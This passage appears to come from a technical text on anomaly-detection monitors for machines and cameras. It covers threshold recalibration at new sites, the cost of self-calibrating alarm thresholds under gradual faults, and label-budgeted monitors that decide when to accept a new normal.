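An operator can reduce false alarms at a new site by raising the threshold. Suppose a 64-dimensional Gaussian detector has a 5% false-positive rate at a threshold of 83.7, and the new site shifts all normal embeddings by 5 standard deviations without changing their spread. At that threshold, the detector gives false alarms on 62% of normal windows, the same rate at which it would catch a fault that shifted the embeddings by the same amount. Raising the threshold to about 115 brings the false-positive rate back to 5%.

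But the detector still measures distance from the old mean. If a fault moves the embeddings by another 5 standard deviations, its chance of detection depends on the direction:

| Direction of the fault | TPR with a higher threshold | TPR with a refitted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Directly away from the old mean | 99% | 62% |
| At right angles to the site's displacement | 45% | 62% |
| Back towards the old mean | about 0.01% | 62% |

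A fault that happens to make the new site resemble the old one would be nearly impossible to detect. Refitting the mean, and the covariance if there is enough data, avoids this problem. But refitting requires new recordings that are known to be normal, which is hardest to confirm just after something has changed.

The other remedy is to pool data from many sites before deployment. This makes false alarms at a new site less likely but, like pooling sessions, hides faults that resemble the differences between sites. For a fixed camera or a single machine, a separate reference for each site seems better.

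### Letting the threshold follow the data

Some monitors recalibrate continuously. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, worked out what this costs for a simple rule. If $q_t$ is the threshold and $e_t$ is 1 when an alarm sounds and 0 otherwise, the next threshold is

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha).$$

The target alarm rate is $\alpha$, and $\eta$ sets how fast the threshold adapts. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each window without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when 10% of windows raise an alarm, so the long-run alarm rate is 10%, whether or not the machine is broken, as long as the threshold stays within bounds.

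If a fault permanently raises every score by $\delta$, the threshold eventually rises by $\delta$ too, and the alarm rate returns to normal even though the fault remains. This adjustment takes $\delta/\eta$ extra alarms, give or take one. At these settings, a fault that raises scores by 4 standard deviations causes 80 extra alarms.

A slow fault is more dangerous. If scores rise by $c$ per window, the alarm rate settles at

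$$\alpha + \frac{c}{\eta},$$

provided the threshold can keep up. With $c = 0.001$, the rate rises from 10% to only 12%, however long the fault goes on. After 8,000 windows the scores are 8 standard deviations too high. In one of Atarmla's simulations, a sudden fault of 4 standard deviations pushed the alarm rate, averaged over a stretch of windows, to 26% before it faded. A gradual fault that reached 8 standard deviations never pushed it above 14%.

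Atarmla also tested a second detector that monitored the alarm rate itself, averaged over 400 windows. When faults grew so slowly that they added only 1.6 percentage points to the alarm rate, this detector caught 3% of those that reached 4 standard deviations and 12% of those that reached 16. When faults grew fast enough to add 3.5 points, it caught all faults of both sizes. Speed therefore mattered much more than final size, although a large enough shift is usually expected to be easy to detect.

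Calibrating the second detector to the actual variation in its alarm rate makes it more sensitive. Each alarm raises the threshold and makes the next alarm less likely, so the alarm rate varies less than it would if alarms were independent. Over 800 windows, its standard deviation is 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.06 under the usual formula for independent events. A detector calibrated to 0.4 caught every drift that raised the alarm rate by 1.2 points, while one calibrated to 1.06 caught none. Neither raised a false alarm in the 40 test runs.

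Suppose an operator requires the monitor to tolerate harmless drift in the scores of up to $v$ per window, in either direction. If a fault pushes the scores up by $2v$ per window while harmless drift pulls them down by $v$, the net rise of $v$ is identical to harmless drift that the monitor must tolerate. No detector can then catch this fault more often than it raises false alarms. This is a worst case, and a detector may do better on average if harmless drift is usually much slower than $v$.

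The total change in the threshold at least shows how much drift it has adapted to. After the gradual fault of 8 standard deviations, the threshold is about 8 standard deviations higher than when it started. An operator can keep a frozen copy of the original detector and check the total change every week, or require a person to approve any change beyond a limit. Neither method shows whether the drift was harmless, but both keep it from going unnoticed.

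### Accepting a new normal

Some lasting changes are harmless, and failing to adapt to them also causes problems. For example, replacing a camera could make an embedding monitor raise alarms permanently, which would make it useless for detecting the next fault.

The monitors in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* deal with this by using true labels as well as inputs. The inputs cost nothing, and the monitors pay for a label when they need to check whether the model is still working. In a test with a harmless shift, the version with a fixed reference kept checking almost every label indefinitely. Another version updated its reference only after enough labels had shown that the model's risk was still below the permitted limit. In the last 100,000 rounds, this version checked between 0.15% and 0.70% of labels, depending on the budget. Both versions raised identical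 alarms for harmful shifts in the cases tested.

The same rule would suit an embedding monitor wherever someone can measure success independently. A robot's operator could accept new recordings as normal after the robot has completed enough tasks in the new conditions, and a factory could refit a bearing monitor after an inspection. The factory would still need to keep the original reference, since an inspection can miss early wear. A surveillance camera performs no task whose success can be measured, so a person would have to watch a sample of the new footage before the monitor learns from it.
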